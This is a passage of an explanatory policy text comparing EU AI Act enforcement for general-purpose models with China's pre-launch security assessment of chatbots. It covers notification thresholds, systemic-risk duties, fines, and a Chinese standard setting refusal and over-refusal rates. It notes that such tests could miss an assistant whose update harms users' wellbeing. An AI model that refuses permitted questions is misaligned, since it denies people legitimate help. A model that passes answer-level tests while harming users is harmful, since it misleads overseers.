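The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

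The Commission can stop a release, but developers do not need its permission to begin one. A developer that trains, or knows it will train, a model with more than 10^25 computing operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model and reduce any "systemic risks". The Act's definition of these includes foreseeable harm to public health or to "society as a whole", so the Commission could argue that a widespread rise in distress counts. The developer does not have to measure such a rise by comparing whole towns or schools, and may well base its assessment on tests of the model alone. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers give the Commission a full report on the model, normally by the time of release, and publish a summary only where it helps to reduce the risk.

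China comes closest to approval regulation. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials test a chatbot before launch and can block its release. Companies may develop models and use them internally without filing, so the Chinese system takes effect later than the one in *Certified Safe*.

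Officials therefore select services for review by their possible effect on society, but judge them by their individual answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer must sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and must not refuse more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The assistant in the running example could get perfect scores both before and after its update, because none of these questions would show how its users feel a month later.
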